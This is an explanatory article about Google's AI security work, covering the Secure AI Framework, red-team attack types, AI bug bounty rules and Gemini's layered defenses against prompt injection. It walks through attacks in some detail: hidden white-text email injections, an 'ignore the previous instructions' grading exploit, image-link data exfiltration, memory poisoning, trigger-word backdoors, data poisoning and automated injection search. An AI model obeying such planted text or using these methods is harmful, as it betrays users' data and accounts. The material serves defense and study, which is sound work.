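# The Google Security Blog on AI: the Secure AI Framework, red teaming, bug bounties and prompt injection

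## The Google Security Blog and the Secure AI Framework

Google's security engineers use the Google Security Blog to explain how they find, respond to and prevent attacks on the company's products and the wider web. Google started it in May 2007 as the Google Online Security Blog. According to Writers Write's *Google Launches Online Security Blog* (2007), the first post was about malware. Google had found 12 million suspicious web addresses, and about 1 million of them used "drive-by downloads", which install software on the computer of anyone who opens the page.

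The blog's authors mostly write about their own work. Among the posts that Google (2026) lists for that spring, a Pixel engineer wrote about the phone's modem, Chrome staff wrote about stolen browser cookies, and the GenAI Security Team wrote about attacks on Google's AI assistant. These authors can include technical detail that outsiders could hardly supply, but when the blog reports a success, the team responsible is usually describing its own results.

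The blog's posts on AI are about either securing AI systems or using AI to protect ordinary software and its users, for instance by spotting scam calls on Android phones. *SAIF in the real world*, a paper by Chuvakin and Stone from Google's cloud computing division, adds a third task, countering attackers who use AI.

*Stronger with every update*, which Google's Chrome Security Team published on July 30, 2026, describes AI's use as a security tool. Early that year the team built an agent on Gemini, Google's family of language models, to search Chrome's code for flaws. The agent found a sandbox escape more than 13 years old. A browser's sandbox keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. With this flaw, an attacker who had already taken over the part of Chrome that draws pages could trick the browser into reading local files.

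Google announced the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 and its AI Red Team's report in July 2023 on The Keyword, its general company blog. It published its criteria for rewarding AI bug reports and its posts on the AI supply chain on the Security Blog, which now has two archives. On the original site, hosted on Google's Blogger service, the newest post in the 2026 archive is Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), from April 23, and there is no notice of a move. The same posts, back to at least October 2025, also appear in the feed for a security section on The Keyword's site (Google, 2026), as does the July 2026 Chrome post.

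### Basic terms

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text in response to a prompt. An AI agent is a system in which such a model uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or browsing the web.

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any outside documents as one run of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits this. In direct prompt injection, users type instructions that make the model behave in ways its developer did not intend. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the model processes for someone else. A jailbreak is a prompt that users write to get forbidden content in their own session; Google's *Risks*, a page on the SAIF website, classifies jailbreaks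 as a type of prompt injection. Indirect injection is the more serious problem for a company with customers, because the victim has done nothing unusual.

A red team attacks its own organization's systems as an adversary would, so that the organization can fix flaws before a real attacker finds them. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Google started its bug bounty, the Vulnerability Reward Program, in 2010.

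### The six elements of SAIF

Google introduced SAIF as "a conceptual framework for secure AI systems". The framework's website describes it as a public version of the framework Google uses internally. SecurityWeek reported that Google hoped SAIF would be as influential as BeyondCorp, its model for controlling employees' access, which led to the "zero trust" principles now standard in the industry.

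Google's implementation guide, *Secure AI Framework Approach*, starts with three preparatory steps. A company should work out what business problem the AI will solve, assemble a team that includes lawyers and data scientists as well as security staff, and teach the team the basics of AI. The six elements follow, and a company can take them up in any order. They would apply, for example, to a retailer's AI assistant that reads emails from anyone who writes in, looks up customers' orders and drafts replies.

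*Expand strong security foundations to the AI ecosystem* is the element closest to ordinary security. Google advises companies to review existing controls, find the gaps that AI opens, and keep an inventory of code, training data and other supply chain assets. For example, encryption that already protects customer records may also have to protect the model from theft. The retailer would add access limits so that the assistant can look up orders but not payroll. Google also suggested in 2023 that companies adapt input sanitization, a defense against SQL injection, in which attackers slip database commands into a web form. The comparison is a little too hopeful, because a programmer can send a database its command and data separately, which prevents the data from running as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so the retailer can filter out emails with known attack phrases and still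 miss a reworded one.

Under *Extend detection and response to bring AI into an organization's threat universe*, Google recommends monitoring the inputs and outputs of AI systems and rewriting incident procedures to cover new types of incident, such as AI privacy violations. The retailer would log every email with the draft it produced, raise an alarm when a draft to one customer contains another customer's address, and decide in advance who may switch off the assistant.

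The guide illustrates *Automate defenses to keep pace with existing and new threats* with an example from malware analysis. An AI system reviews the code of a malicious program, and the analyst then asks it for a YARA rule, a pattern that scanners use to recognize the same malware elsewhere. People still decide what counts as a threat and how to respond. At the retailer, a second model could screen incoming mail for planted instructions, and staff could judge the doubtful cases.

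*Harmonize platform level controls to ensure consistent security across the organization* deals with a company's other assistants, since large companies rarely have only one. Google advises reviewing all AI use periodically and keeping overlapping tools and control frameworks to a minimum. If the retailer's marketing department builds its own assistant, it should reuse the existing filters, access roles and logs.

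The main control under *Adapt controls to adjust mitigations and create faster feedback loops for AI deployment* is the red team exercise. Google stresses that a finding should improve the defenses in general, and that a new kind of attack should go into the training data. Testers at the retailer would send the assistant poisoned emails, and every email that worked would become a permanent test case.

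*Contextualize AI system risks in surrounding business processes* requires an inventory of models, a risk profile for each use, and a clear split of duties with outside suppliers. Google expects systems that affect people's health or finances to need heavier protection than marketing systems. Chuvakin and Stone compare three imaginary assistants: an internal helper for new employees, a chatbot open to the internet, and a support agent that can cancel orders and make replacement purchases. Prompt injection is possible in all three, but the risk is higher when strangers can reach the assistant, and higher still when it can also take actions. For the retailer, letting the assistant issue refunds is therefore a separate decision from letting it draft replies, even with the same model and emails.

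### The risk map

The six elements describe good management. They do not show where in an AI system something can go wrong, and for that Google drew the SAIF risk map. Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas:

- Data covers the original sources, their filtering and processing, and the final training set.
- Infrastructure covers the code and frameworks, the training process, storage, and the systems that put a model into service.
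- The model area holds the model itself and the handling of its inputs and outputs.
- The application area holds the product that people use and any agents it calls on.

Data has its own area because in AI, data helps determine how a product behaves, as code does. Training data shapes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior, so an attacker who alters the data can change the product without changing its code.

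Google lists 15 risks across these areas and assigns each to model creators (who train or develop models), model consumers (who build products with them), or both.

| Risk | What happens | Who can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker alters training data to degrade the model or plant a hidden trigger | Creators |
| Unauthorized training data | A developer trains on data it has no right to use | Creators |
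| Model source tampering | An attacker changes the model's code, dependencies or weights | Creators |
| Excessive data handling | A company collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creators |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both |
| Model deployment tampering | An attacker changes the software that puts the model into service | Both |
| Denial of ML service | Costly or repeated queries make the model unavailable | Consumers |
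| Model reverse engineering | Someone clones the model by studying its answers | Consumers |
| Insecure integrated component | A flaw in a plugin or connected program lets an attacker in | Consumers |
| Prompt injection | The model carries out instructions planted in its prompt | Both |
| Model evasion | Slight changes to an input, such as stickers on a stop sign, produce a wrong result | Both |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private data from its training, prompts or chats | Both |
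| Inferred sensitive data | The model infers private facts that its training data did not contain | Both |
| Insecure model output | An application passes on the model's output without checking it | Consumers |
| Rogue actions | An agent takes an action that nobody intended | Consumers |

Several of these have already happened outside the laboratory. Google's examples include the leak of Meta's Llama model and an attack on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, in which a test version of the package installed a compromised component. SAIF's term "rogue actions" includes an agent's accidental mistakes, while Google's bounty rules use it only for actions that an attacker causes.

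Google's *Controls* lists 24 remedies in six groups. Sixteen deal with data, infrastructure, models or applications, and each is listed with the risks it addresses and the party that can implement it. The other eight cover assurance, such as red teaming, and governance, such as internal policies, and Google wants companies to apply them to every risk.

If the retailer rents its model from a supplier, Google classes the retailer as a model consumer and divides the work on prompt injection between the two. The supplier can train the model to resist planted instructions, and both can filter inputs and outputs. The retailer alone is responsible for rogue actions, and should limit the assistant's permissions, ask for approval before the assistant changes anything, and check its output. This is reasonable insofar as only the retailer knows which tools it has connected. It is also convenient for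 suppliers, including Google, because the customer has to contain the effects of a weakness in the supplier's model that lets a stranger's email redirect the assistant.

### SAIF 2.0 and the security of agents

By 2025 agents had become the main worry. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced SAIF 2.0 on October 6 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, a post on The Keyword. The extension consists of a risk map for agents, new security features in Google's own agents, and the donation of the map's data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

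Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) explained the thinking behind it that May in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, which examines how each step of an agent's work can fail. The agent takes in a request together with outside material. The model plans a series of steps, calls tools to carry them out, and often revises the plan after seeing the results, so an attacker's planted text can get in at every round. Memory can make an attack last. If the retailer's assistant stored a false "fact" from a malicious email, such as that a certain customer never has to pay for returns, the attack would continue in later conversations. Displaying the answer is also risky because an attacker can get the agent to write an image link with private data in the address, and the data leaks when the user's browser fetches the image.

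Díaz and colleagues reduce the dangers to two, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and propose three principles against them.

Agents must have well-defined human controllers. The system has to distinguish its controllers' instructions from everything else it processes, and it should ask for explicit confirmation before any critical or irreversible action, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing a major payment or changing security settings. In the retailer's case, the controllers are its support staff, not the customers who write in.

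An agent's powers must be limited. Traditional security practice gives a program a fixed set of permissions, the fewest it needs. Díaz and colleagues want an agent's permissions to narrow further for each request, so that an agent cannot delete files while helping with creative writing, for example. The agent must not be able to extend its own permissions, and users must be able to inspect and revoke them.

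An agent's actions and planning must be observable. Developers should log the inputs, the tools the agent used, the parameters it passed to them, the outputs and, ideally, the intermediate reasoning. They should also label each available action, for example as reading data or changing something, so that automatic checks and human reviewers know what kind of action it is. The corresponding control on Google's list, agent observability, is marked "New".

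To enforce these principles, Google combines two types of defense. The first, which Google calls deterministic, consists of fixed rules outside the model. A program called a policy engine intercepts each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In an example from Díaz and colleagues, the engine blocks any purchase above $500 and requests confirmation for those between $100 and $500. Planted instructions cannot override the limit, because the rule does not depend on the model's judgment.

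Rules handle context poorly, though. An agent that sends an email after reading a document may be sending a colleague the summary its user requested, or it may be leaking data because of an instruction in the document. One of the paper's sample rules stops an agent from emailing outsiders after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. The retailer could not extend that rule to all untrusted material without having an employee approve every reply, since the assistant's job is to read and answer strangers' emails. It would need narrower rules, perhaps that replies go only to the sender and mention only the sender's own orders.

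The other type of defense uses AI models. Developers can train the main model on examples of attacks so that it ignores injected instructions, use smaller "guard models" to look for signs of attack in inputs and outputs, or have a model estimate whether a plan is likely to end badly. These defenses handle context and unfamiliar wording better than rules do, but they can fail unpredictably, so they can't be the only protection for an irreversible action. When the two types are combined, the rules limit the damage an attack can do, and the models make it less likely that an attack reaches those limits. The argument for this design is persuasive, but Díaz and colleagues report no measurements of either layer. Google published its tests of Gemini's defenses separately.

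### Is SAIF too general, and does it sell Google Cloud?

SAIF's six elements are hard to audit because they contain few requirements that a company can fail to meet. Google describes the guide's advice as "high level" and lets the choice of specific controls depend on the system and its use. The guide does not specify how often a red team should test, what share of attacks a defense should stop or how long a company should keep its logs, so a firm could say in good faith that it follows SAIF after holding some meetings and writing a policy.

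The risk map partly answers the objection. Its controls have names and owners, so an auditor can at least ask the retailer for its assistant's permissions and logs. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* turns the map into a questionnaire. Companies answer questions such as whether they test their models against adversarial inputs and whether they deploy agents that act for users, then receive a report of the risks that apply to them and the controls that may help. An outside firm, LatticeFlow AI, has gone further and set SAIF out as coded risks and controls, including five controls for data poisoning.

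None of this supplies the missing thresholds. A company could claim to satisfy Google's control "Use techniques to make AI models robust to adversarial inputs" after ten test attacks or ten thousand. The questionnaire relies on a company's answers about itself. Google's lists are also not entirely consistent. The list of risks gives output validation as the only control for insecure model output, but the list of controls matches output validation to four other risks and omits that one. Chuvakin and Stone call SAIF an "umbrella framework" whose elements map onto other standards, such as the secure development guidelines of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. That description seems about right. SAIF is useful for finding what a company has overlooked, but a certificate of compliance with it would not mean much.

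Google's cloud staff openly connect SAIF to the products they sell. Chuvakin and Stone write that Google Cloud is building products such as AI Protection around SAIF's principles. Curry and Chuvakin (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter for security executives, call the controls "technology-agnostic" and then explain how to implement them on Google Cloud. They recommend Model Armor for inspecting prompts and outputs, Gemini as a guard model, Apigee as a gateway, and Google's own access management for permissions. A security chief who followed the January guidance exactly would buy all of these from Google.

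A company can follow the framework without making those purchases, however. Google names none of its cloud products in the 2023 implementation guide or in the lists of risks and controls. In the 2026 guidance, Curry and Chuvakin advise companies to clean their data before it reaches the model, to check all of the model's inputs and outputs, and to have an agent act under its user's identity, so that it can access only what that user may access. The retailer could do all of this on a competitor's cloud or on its own servers. Google still benefits, because a customer that has organized its AI security by SAIF's categories will find Google's products already sorted under them.

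## How Google's red team and bug bounty find flaws in AI products

Google recommends in SAIF that companies attack their own AI systems, and in July 2023 it explained how it does this. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) describes the AI Red Team, a group of hackers with AI expertise who imitate the company's likely attackers, from foreign governments to criminals and malicious insiders. Fabian headed Google's red teams. The term "red team" goes back to the Cold War, when a "red" team played the Soviet Union in American war games.

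Fabian and Crisp distinguish red teaming from adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, engineers probe one part of a system, for instance by looking for prompts that make a language model produce something undesirable. A red team plays an attacker with a particular goal and carries out the whole attack. If the goal were to steal an executive's email, adversarial testing could show that a mail assistant's model follows instructions hidden in a message. A red team would also have to get the message past the spam filter, find a way to send the stolen text out, and avoid setting off an alarm. Google expects product engineers to do the adversarial testing themselves, and it later automated such tests for Gemini.

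The red team takes attacks from published research and tries them on Google's real products. This longer exercise is worthwhile because laboratory results can overstate or understate the risk. Some attacks in research papers do not work on a deployed product, while a weakness that looks harmless in an isolated model can be catastrophic in a product with access to sensitive data.

### The six attack types

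Fabian and Crisp expect most attacks on AI systems to be ordinary hacking. For the rest, they list six types they consider realistic, alongside an existing catalog from the nonprofit MITRE.

In a prompt attack, someone plants instructions in text that a program passes to a language model. In one example, "Angler's Luck", a webmail service sends every incoming email to a general-purpose model to classify as phishing or legitimate. A phisher adds a paragraph in white letters on a white background, telling the model to classify the email as legitimate. The recipient sees nothing unusual, but the model reads the hidden paragraph and may obey it, in which case the email arrives without a warning. The phisher loses nothing if the trick fails, so a phisher who merely suspects that a model is screening the mail has little reason not to add the paragraph to every message.

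The phishing example is an indirect prompt injection. Fabian and Crisp also give an example of a direct one, which targets a teacher's grammar checker. The checker gives the model several sentences marked correct or incorrect, followed by the student's sentence. A student who adds an order to ignore the previous instructions and say "correct" can pass with any sentence.

Training data extraction recovers text that a model memorized. Fabian and Crisp cite an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with a language model, then used a statistical test to identify passages that had probably been in its training data. The researchers recovered several people's names, addresses and phone numbers, even though the data had appeared only once. An attacker targeting a particular person could instead start a sentence about why John Doe has been missing work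 and let an email autocomplete trained on private mail finish it.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off. In one example, a student gets access to a model that grades essays and trains it a little further, so that any essay containing the word "Serendipity" earns the best grade. Attackers can also hide ordinary malicious code in a model's files, because many model file formats can carry instructions that run when someone loads them. A person who downloads a free model for rating photos could install malware that way.

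Data poisoning can produce the same backdoor without any access to the model. The student adds "Serendipity" to all the top-graded essays in the training data, and the model learns to associate the word with a top grade. If a model is trained on the open web, an attacker could buy expired domains that once carried articles about a politician and fill them with praise for that politician. Fabian and Crisp cite research indicating that control of 0.01% of a dataset may be enough.

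Adversarial examples are inputs, often images, with small changes that cause a model to give a badly wrong answer. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which changes will mislead it. An attacker without a copy can experiment on a similar model, since an image that fools one model often fools another. The harm depends on how the model is used. Getting the attacker's own photo into an online gallery of celebrities is trivial, but the same method can get a banned photo past a social network's safety filter.

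The last type, exfiltration, is theft of the model. A thief can phish an engineer, move through the company's network and copy the model's files. A thief can also open a competing website, forward customers' questions to the original model, store the answers, and train a copy on them.

Fabian and Crisp draw fairly conventional lessons. Security testers need to work with AI specialists, because attacks on AI quickly become complicated. Ordinary access controls help a lot, particularly against backdoors and poisoning. Defenders can detect many of the attacks by the usual methods, though prompt attacks may take several layers of defense. The team should try each new technique it learns on products it has already tested. Fabian and Crisp also concede that some attacks may have no simple fix, but they don't say which.

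The Google red team's examples are illustrations, some taken from published research. They do not show how many exercises the team ran, what it found in any named product or what share of its attacks succeeded. Readers can learn what Google was worried about in 2023, but not how well its products resisted attacks.

### How the team works now

Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) list the same six types in *How Google Does It*. By then Fabian was comparing attacks on AI to social engineering, in which attackers talk people into things. A conventional exploit tends to work the same way every time, but a model's behavior is probabilistic, so an attacker can keep probing until the model starts to go wrong. Many attacks on AI, including prompt injection, require no advanced mathematics.

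Fabian also says that a model by itself is seldom an attractive target, unless the attacker wants its weights. Most security problems appear only once the model is part of a product. By his account, real attacks on AI were still rare in March 2026, so defenders had few breaches to learn from and relied more on simulated ones.

The team begins an exercise by deciding the attacker's identity, abilities and goals, then plans the steps of the attack. Sometimes the traditional red team breaks into an internal system first, and the AI specialists continue from there into the systems that train or run a model. The testers may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages, and they may not bribe, coerce or threaten anyone. They work with synthetic accounts and must not touch real customer data, even when they find a flaw that would expose it.

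They also log everything they do and afterwards compare the log with what the defenders noticed. Google could presumably use these logs to calculate how often its defenders catch an attack, but Fabian and Rosenblatt don't publish that figure.

### From attack types to bounty rules

A red team can try only the attacks its members think of, and Google had long paid outsiders to report ordinary security flaws. On October 26, 2023, Richardson and Hansen (2023) announced a bug bounty for generative AI in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, published on The Keyword. Google (2023) published the criteria on the Security Blog the same day, as part of its response to commitments it had made at the White House. It based the criteria on the red team's list but merged backdoors and data poisoning into one category.

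| Category | Google pays for | Google does not pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that victims cannot see and that change their account or assets; injections into tools whose answers decide something that directly affects victims; extraction of a model's initial prompt, if it contains sensitive information | Jailbreaks, false statements and forbidden content in the user's own session |
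| Training data extraction | Recovery of sensitive, non-public data | Recovery of public or harmless data |
| Manipulating models | Backdoors and poisoned training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | No separate exclusion |
| Adversarial perturbation | Reliable errors in a security control that an attacker can exploit | Errors with no plausible route to harm |
| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or details of a model that is not confidential |

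Google also excluded copyright complaints, flaws it already knew about, and harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question when the answer is online.

Under these criteria, a researcher who found the "Angler's Luck" flaw in Gmail would have a good claim to a reward, because the filter's answer determines whether a victim gets a warning. The most important test is whether the flaw harms someone other than the person typing. Google pays for a report that a stranger's email can make a Google assistant delete the recipient's files, but if a user gets the same assistant to write something forbidden, Google treats that as a content problem and pays nothing. The criteria also exclude some attacks on the red team's list. Fabian and Crisp count it as a form of exfiltration when a competing website clones a model through its answers, but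 a researcher who demonstrated this would earn nothing, because the copy is inexact.

Google ran the AI bounty as part of its Abuse VRP, which covers features that people can misuse at scale, for example by flooding Google Maps with fake reviews to change a business's rating. As of March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* set rewards from $100 to $13,337, depending on an attack's probability and impact.

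In the first year, Google (2025) said it received over 150 AI bug reports and paid over $55,000 in rewards, or roughly $370 per report. It said that one in six reports led to key improvements. A live hacking event for language model products produced 35 more reports and over $87,000 in rewards, about $2,500 per report. One of the findings used prompt injection to steal data from Bard, the name of Google's chatbot at the time.

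### The AI VRP

In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws into a separate bug bounty program, the AI VRP. Kotsovinos and Flynn said rewards for AI-related issues had totaled over $430,000 by then. The old arrangement had confused people, and two Google engineering managers conceded in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

The AI VRP has eight categories. The most serious is the rogue action, in which an attacker changes a victim's account or data, followed by the leak of sensitive information without the user's approval. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* gives the other six:

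- planting web code that makes convincing phishing possible on a Google site
- stealing a model's parameters
- lastingly manipulating a victim's AI environment
- getting at other data
- switching on server features without authorization
- causing a lasting denial of service

Lasting manipulation could start with something as small as a calendar invitation whose text redirects the victim's assistant.

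Rewards also depend on the product. Google's flagship tier includes the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications. Its standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the rest of Workspace, and a third tier covers most other products with AI features. Reporting a rogue action earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product and $15,000 for a standard one. Reporting a leak of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either of those tiers and $10,000 in the third. Multipliers can raise the payment for a single report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

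Google's bounty programs together paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers in 2025, a record. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* does not give the AI VRP's share, but it mentions that the Chrome program now also has reward categories for AI features. It also describes a live AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000.

The Tokyo rewards and the two earlier sums add up to more than $540,000, well above the total that Kotsovinos and Flynn gave in October. Google may have settled some of the Tokyo rewards later, or some may have been for flaws outside AI. BestHub's *Google’s 15‑Year Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $81.6 Million, 2025 Rewards Jump 40%* gives the only annual figure for AI, $890,000, or about 5% of that year's total. The same article wrongly converts $811,000 into "approximately $81.1 k", so its AI figure may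 also be wrong.

### Should Google pay for jailbreaks?

Google's AI VRP excludes reports whose only result is bad content, but its top reward is for indirect prompt injections that cause a rogue action. SecurityWeek reported that the program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases in which a model behaves in ways its developer did not want), which is too broad a description of how it treats prompt injection.

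Google argues that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The program exists to get reports of security and abuse flaws to Google quickly and to pay for them promptly. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback button inside each product records details that the safety teams need, such as the model version and the user's context, and that the remedy for content issues is long-term training of the whole model. The argument has some merit, because an engineer can repair a faulty permission check and confirm that the repair works, but a model trained to refuse one wording of a jailbreak may still accept another. Paying a bounty for every successful wording would be expensive and might never end.

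The point about missing details is weaker because Google designs the form. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that Google's bounty form leaves such details to open-ended text. Google could add a field for the model version. The paper also found that researchers often do not know where to report a flaw, and a separate channel for content adds to the confusion.

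Competitors' programs are a stronger objection to Google's exclusion of jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Anthropic program that pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that get a model to answer a fixed set of harmful biological questions. OpenAI has offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that defeats all five of its own biology questions. A fixed set of questions makes success easy to check and keeps out trivial reports. Both programs are small, because they admit only approved researchers who sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's general safety bounty excludes forbidden content much as Google's does. The post still recommends that Google reward jailbreaks that yield dangerous information. Google's reasons justify keeping jailbreaks out of the AI VRP, but they don't rule out a narrow program for the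 dangerous ones.

Google's position is common in the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, whose title echoes a line in Google's abuse rules. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of policies and jailbreaking in 27%, apparently counting only the policies that address AI risks. They also compared the policies with 320 public incidents and found that vendors concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concern content safety. A company's bounty program can therefore exclude the most common kind of publicly reported failure.

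### Are the rewards too low?

The same forum post calls for all the AI companies to raise their maximum rewards, and lists Google's as still $20,000 in 2026. Google pays far more in its Android program. SecurityWeek reported in 2026 that the program's top reward had risen from $1 million to $1.5 million, for an attack on the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones that requires no action by the owner and persists on the device.

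That comparison exaggerates the gap, because such an attack takes rare skill, whereas an injection may take only a well-placed sentence. Google's live hacking events in 2025 offer a fairer comparison. Researchers earned about $5,700 per report at the AI event in Tokyo, slightly more than at the mixed event in Mexico City and less than half of the $12,300 at the cloud event. Rewards for AI flaws are not low by those standards. But an attack that makes an assistant hand over a victim's email does no less harm because it was easy to write, and a criminal might value it at more than $15,000.

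### The pause in the open-source program

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its Open Source Software VRP. That program, which dates from 2022, pays for reports of flaws in software whose code Google publishes, such as the programming language Go. It is separate from the AI VRP, which covers Google's AI products. AI's only connection to the pause was that people were using it to write reports about ordinary software.

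*Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) recounts that Google complained in March of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". Some explained in detail how to trigger a flaw that did not exist. Others identified real coding mistakes in parts of a program that an attacker could never reach. Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped rewarding certain minor flaws, but the reports kept coming. In October it said that the "vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid.

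The pause is partial. In *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Markovic (2026) writes that reports from before October 1 are unaffected and that the Cloud VRP may still accept reports of some flaws in open-source code that affect cloud products. Researchers can still report weaknesses in the open-source supply chain, or submit a fix to a separate program that pays for security improvements.

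Google still uses automated bug hunting, and Keverenge notes that the company's own PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of one common type in its web applications. But false reports now take almost no effort to write, and engineers still have to spend time rejecting them. For the same reason, Google has cut standard rewards in its Chrome program and asked for short reports that prove the bug exists. It has promised an update on the open-source program in the first quarter of 2027.

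## How Google defends Gemini against prompt injection

Google's AI bounty pays its top reward for indirect prompt injections that cause rogue actions. Since 2025, Google has published several accounts of how it tries to stop these attacks. *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software, and describes six layers of defense, starting with the model's training.

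### One email, six layers

Suppose Maria asks Gemini to summarize her unread email. One message looks like a hotel confirmation, but the sender has added white text below the signature, instructing Gemini to display an image whose web address contains Maria's home address, delete her Saturday appointments, and tell her to call a phone number about a problem with her payment.

The email first has to get past Gmail's ordinary filters, which Google says block more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure does not measure how well the filters detect instructions meant for an AI, and a hotel confirmation containing such instructions may not look like spam.

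When Maria makes her request, *content classifiers* search the retrieved emails for malicious instructions. These are separate machine learning models that Google built using a catalog of attacks, including some reported by bounty hunters. If they flag only the hotel email, Gemini summarizes the rest, but it gives no summary if they flag everything. Google was still rolling the classifiers out in June 2025. They will probably do best on attacks that resemble those in the catalog, so they could miss a malicious instruction phrased like ordinary hotel correspondence. If Google made them stricter, Maria's summary might also leave out harmless emails, such as a newsletter about prompt injection.

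If the classifiers miss the email, Google surrounds its text in the prompt with reminders that Gemini should do what the user asked and ignore any instructions in the email. Google calls this *security thought reinforcement*. The reminders are easy to add and change, but they are only more text in the same prompt, and an attacker can write text to counter them.

Google also trains Gemini on examples of attacks, a method called *model hardening*, to make it less likely to follow the email's instructions. In *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, acknowledges that "no model is completely immune" even after this training.

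If Gemini obeys all three orders, the remaining layers have to limit the damage. Gemini does not display images from external URLs, so the image fails to load and Maria's home address does not leak. Google says the same rule protects Gemini from EchoLeak, an attack that steals data through images without the victim clicking anything. Gemini also checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites, and replaces bad ones with the words "suspicious link removed". Safe Browsing may not yet flag a site that the attacker set up that morning.

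The *user confirmation framework* makes Gemini list Saturday's appointments and ask Maria before deleting them. She asked only for a summary, so she will probably refuse. Confirmation works less well when the attacker's action resembles the one the user wanted, or when people have approved so many requests that they no longer read them. It also covers only actions that Google has classed as risky.

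The phone number gets past both layers because it involves no link and no action. Gemini includes it in the summary, and Maria may trust it more than she would trust the email. 0DIN, a bug bounty for AI models, describes this kind of flaw in *Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. A hidden instruction in an email gave the victim a manipulated summary that seemed to come from Gemini. 0DIN rated the social impact as moderate.

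The last layer is a warning that Maria sees when one of the defenses has dealt with an attack. It links to a help page. If every defense misses an attack, she sees no warning, so the lack of one doesn't mean the summary is safe.

How well the layers work together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If the classifiers, the reminders and the hardened model each missed a tenth of attacks independently, one attack in a thousand would get past all three, but if they all missed the same tenth, one in ten would. All three rely on a trained model to interpret text, so they are likely to miss some of the same attacks.

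### How Google updates the defenses

Attackers can reword an injection as soon as a defense blocks it. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", and describes how Google keeps its layers of defense up to date.

Google learns of new attacks from its human red teams, automated tools that generate and refine attacks, the AI VRP, and public reports, including social media posts. If a bounty hunter reported the phone number trick, Google's staff would reproduce it, check that it was new, classify it by technique and impact, assign it to the people responsible for the affected product, and then add it to a central catalog.

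One example is not enough to train a defense, so Google uses a system called Simula to produce synthetic variants. A variant might replace the hotel with a bank and the email with a shared document. Google retrains its classifiers on some of the variants and validates them on the rest. It also gives new instructions to other defenses that rely on language models, and further hardens Gemini itself.

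Google can change its deterministic defenses faster than it can retrain a model, because a central policy engine applies them from a configuration file. These defenses include confirmations, link checks and limits on which tools an agent may use in sequence. For an urgent threat, Google can add a rule that blocks a particular pattern of text, but a reworded attack can get past it.

Google then simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications with and without the new defense to measure how much it contributes. This is a sensible design, but Gavish doesn't publish the results. He gives only one figure, a 75% increase in the synthetic data the new workflow generates for testing, which doesn't measure how many attacks Google stops. He also writes that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks, but doesn't give the rate before or after.

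The examples in the validation set are new to the classifier, but they are variants of attacks already in the catalog. A good score would show that the classifier can recognize new forms of known attacks, but it would be little evidence that the classifier can recognize a kind of attack nobody has reported.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind described its automated tests in more detail in a white paper in May 2025. In the tests, an imaginary agent handles a user's email. The user has already mentioned something private in the conversation, such as a passport number, and now asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker.

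The attacker has not seen the conversation, so the injection can't refer to its details. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the testers therefore try each finished injection on a varied set of conversations and count how often it works, which is a harder test to pass than getting a model to misbehave once.

Computers write the injections by trial and error:

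- In the *actor critic* attack, one model proposes an injection, and the system under attack returns a score for how likely it is to succeed. The attacking model uses the score to write a better one.
- *Beam search* starts with a plain order, adds random pieces of text to it, and keeps the additions that raise the score.
- *Tree of attacks with pruning* has a model write several versions, drop the weak ones and develop the others. It does not need the scores.

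Most real attackers would never see such scores, so the first two methods give the attacker an unusual advantage. Google does this on purpose, because surviving only weak attacks is little evidence that a defense works.

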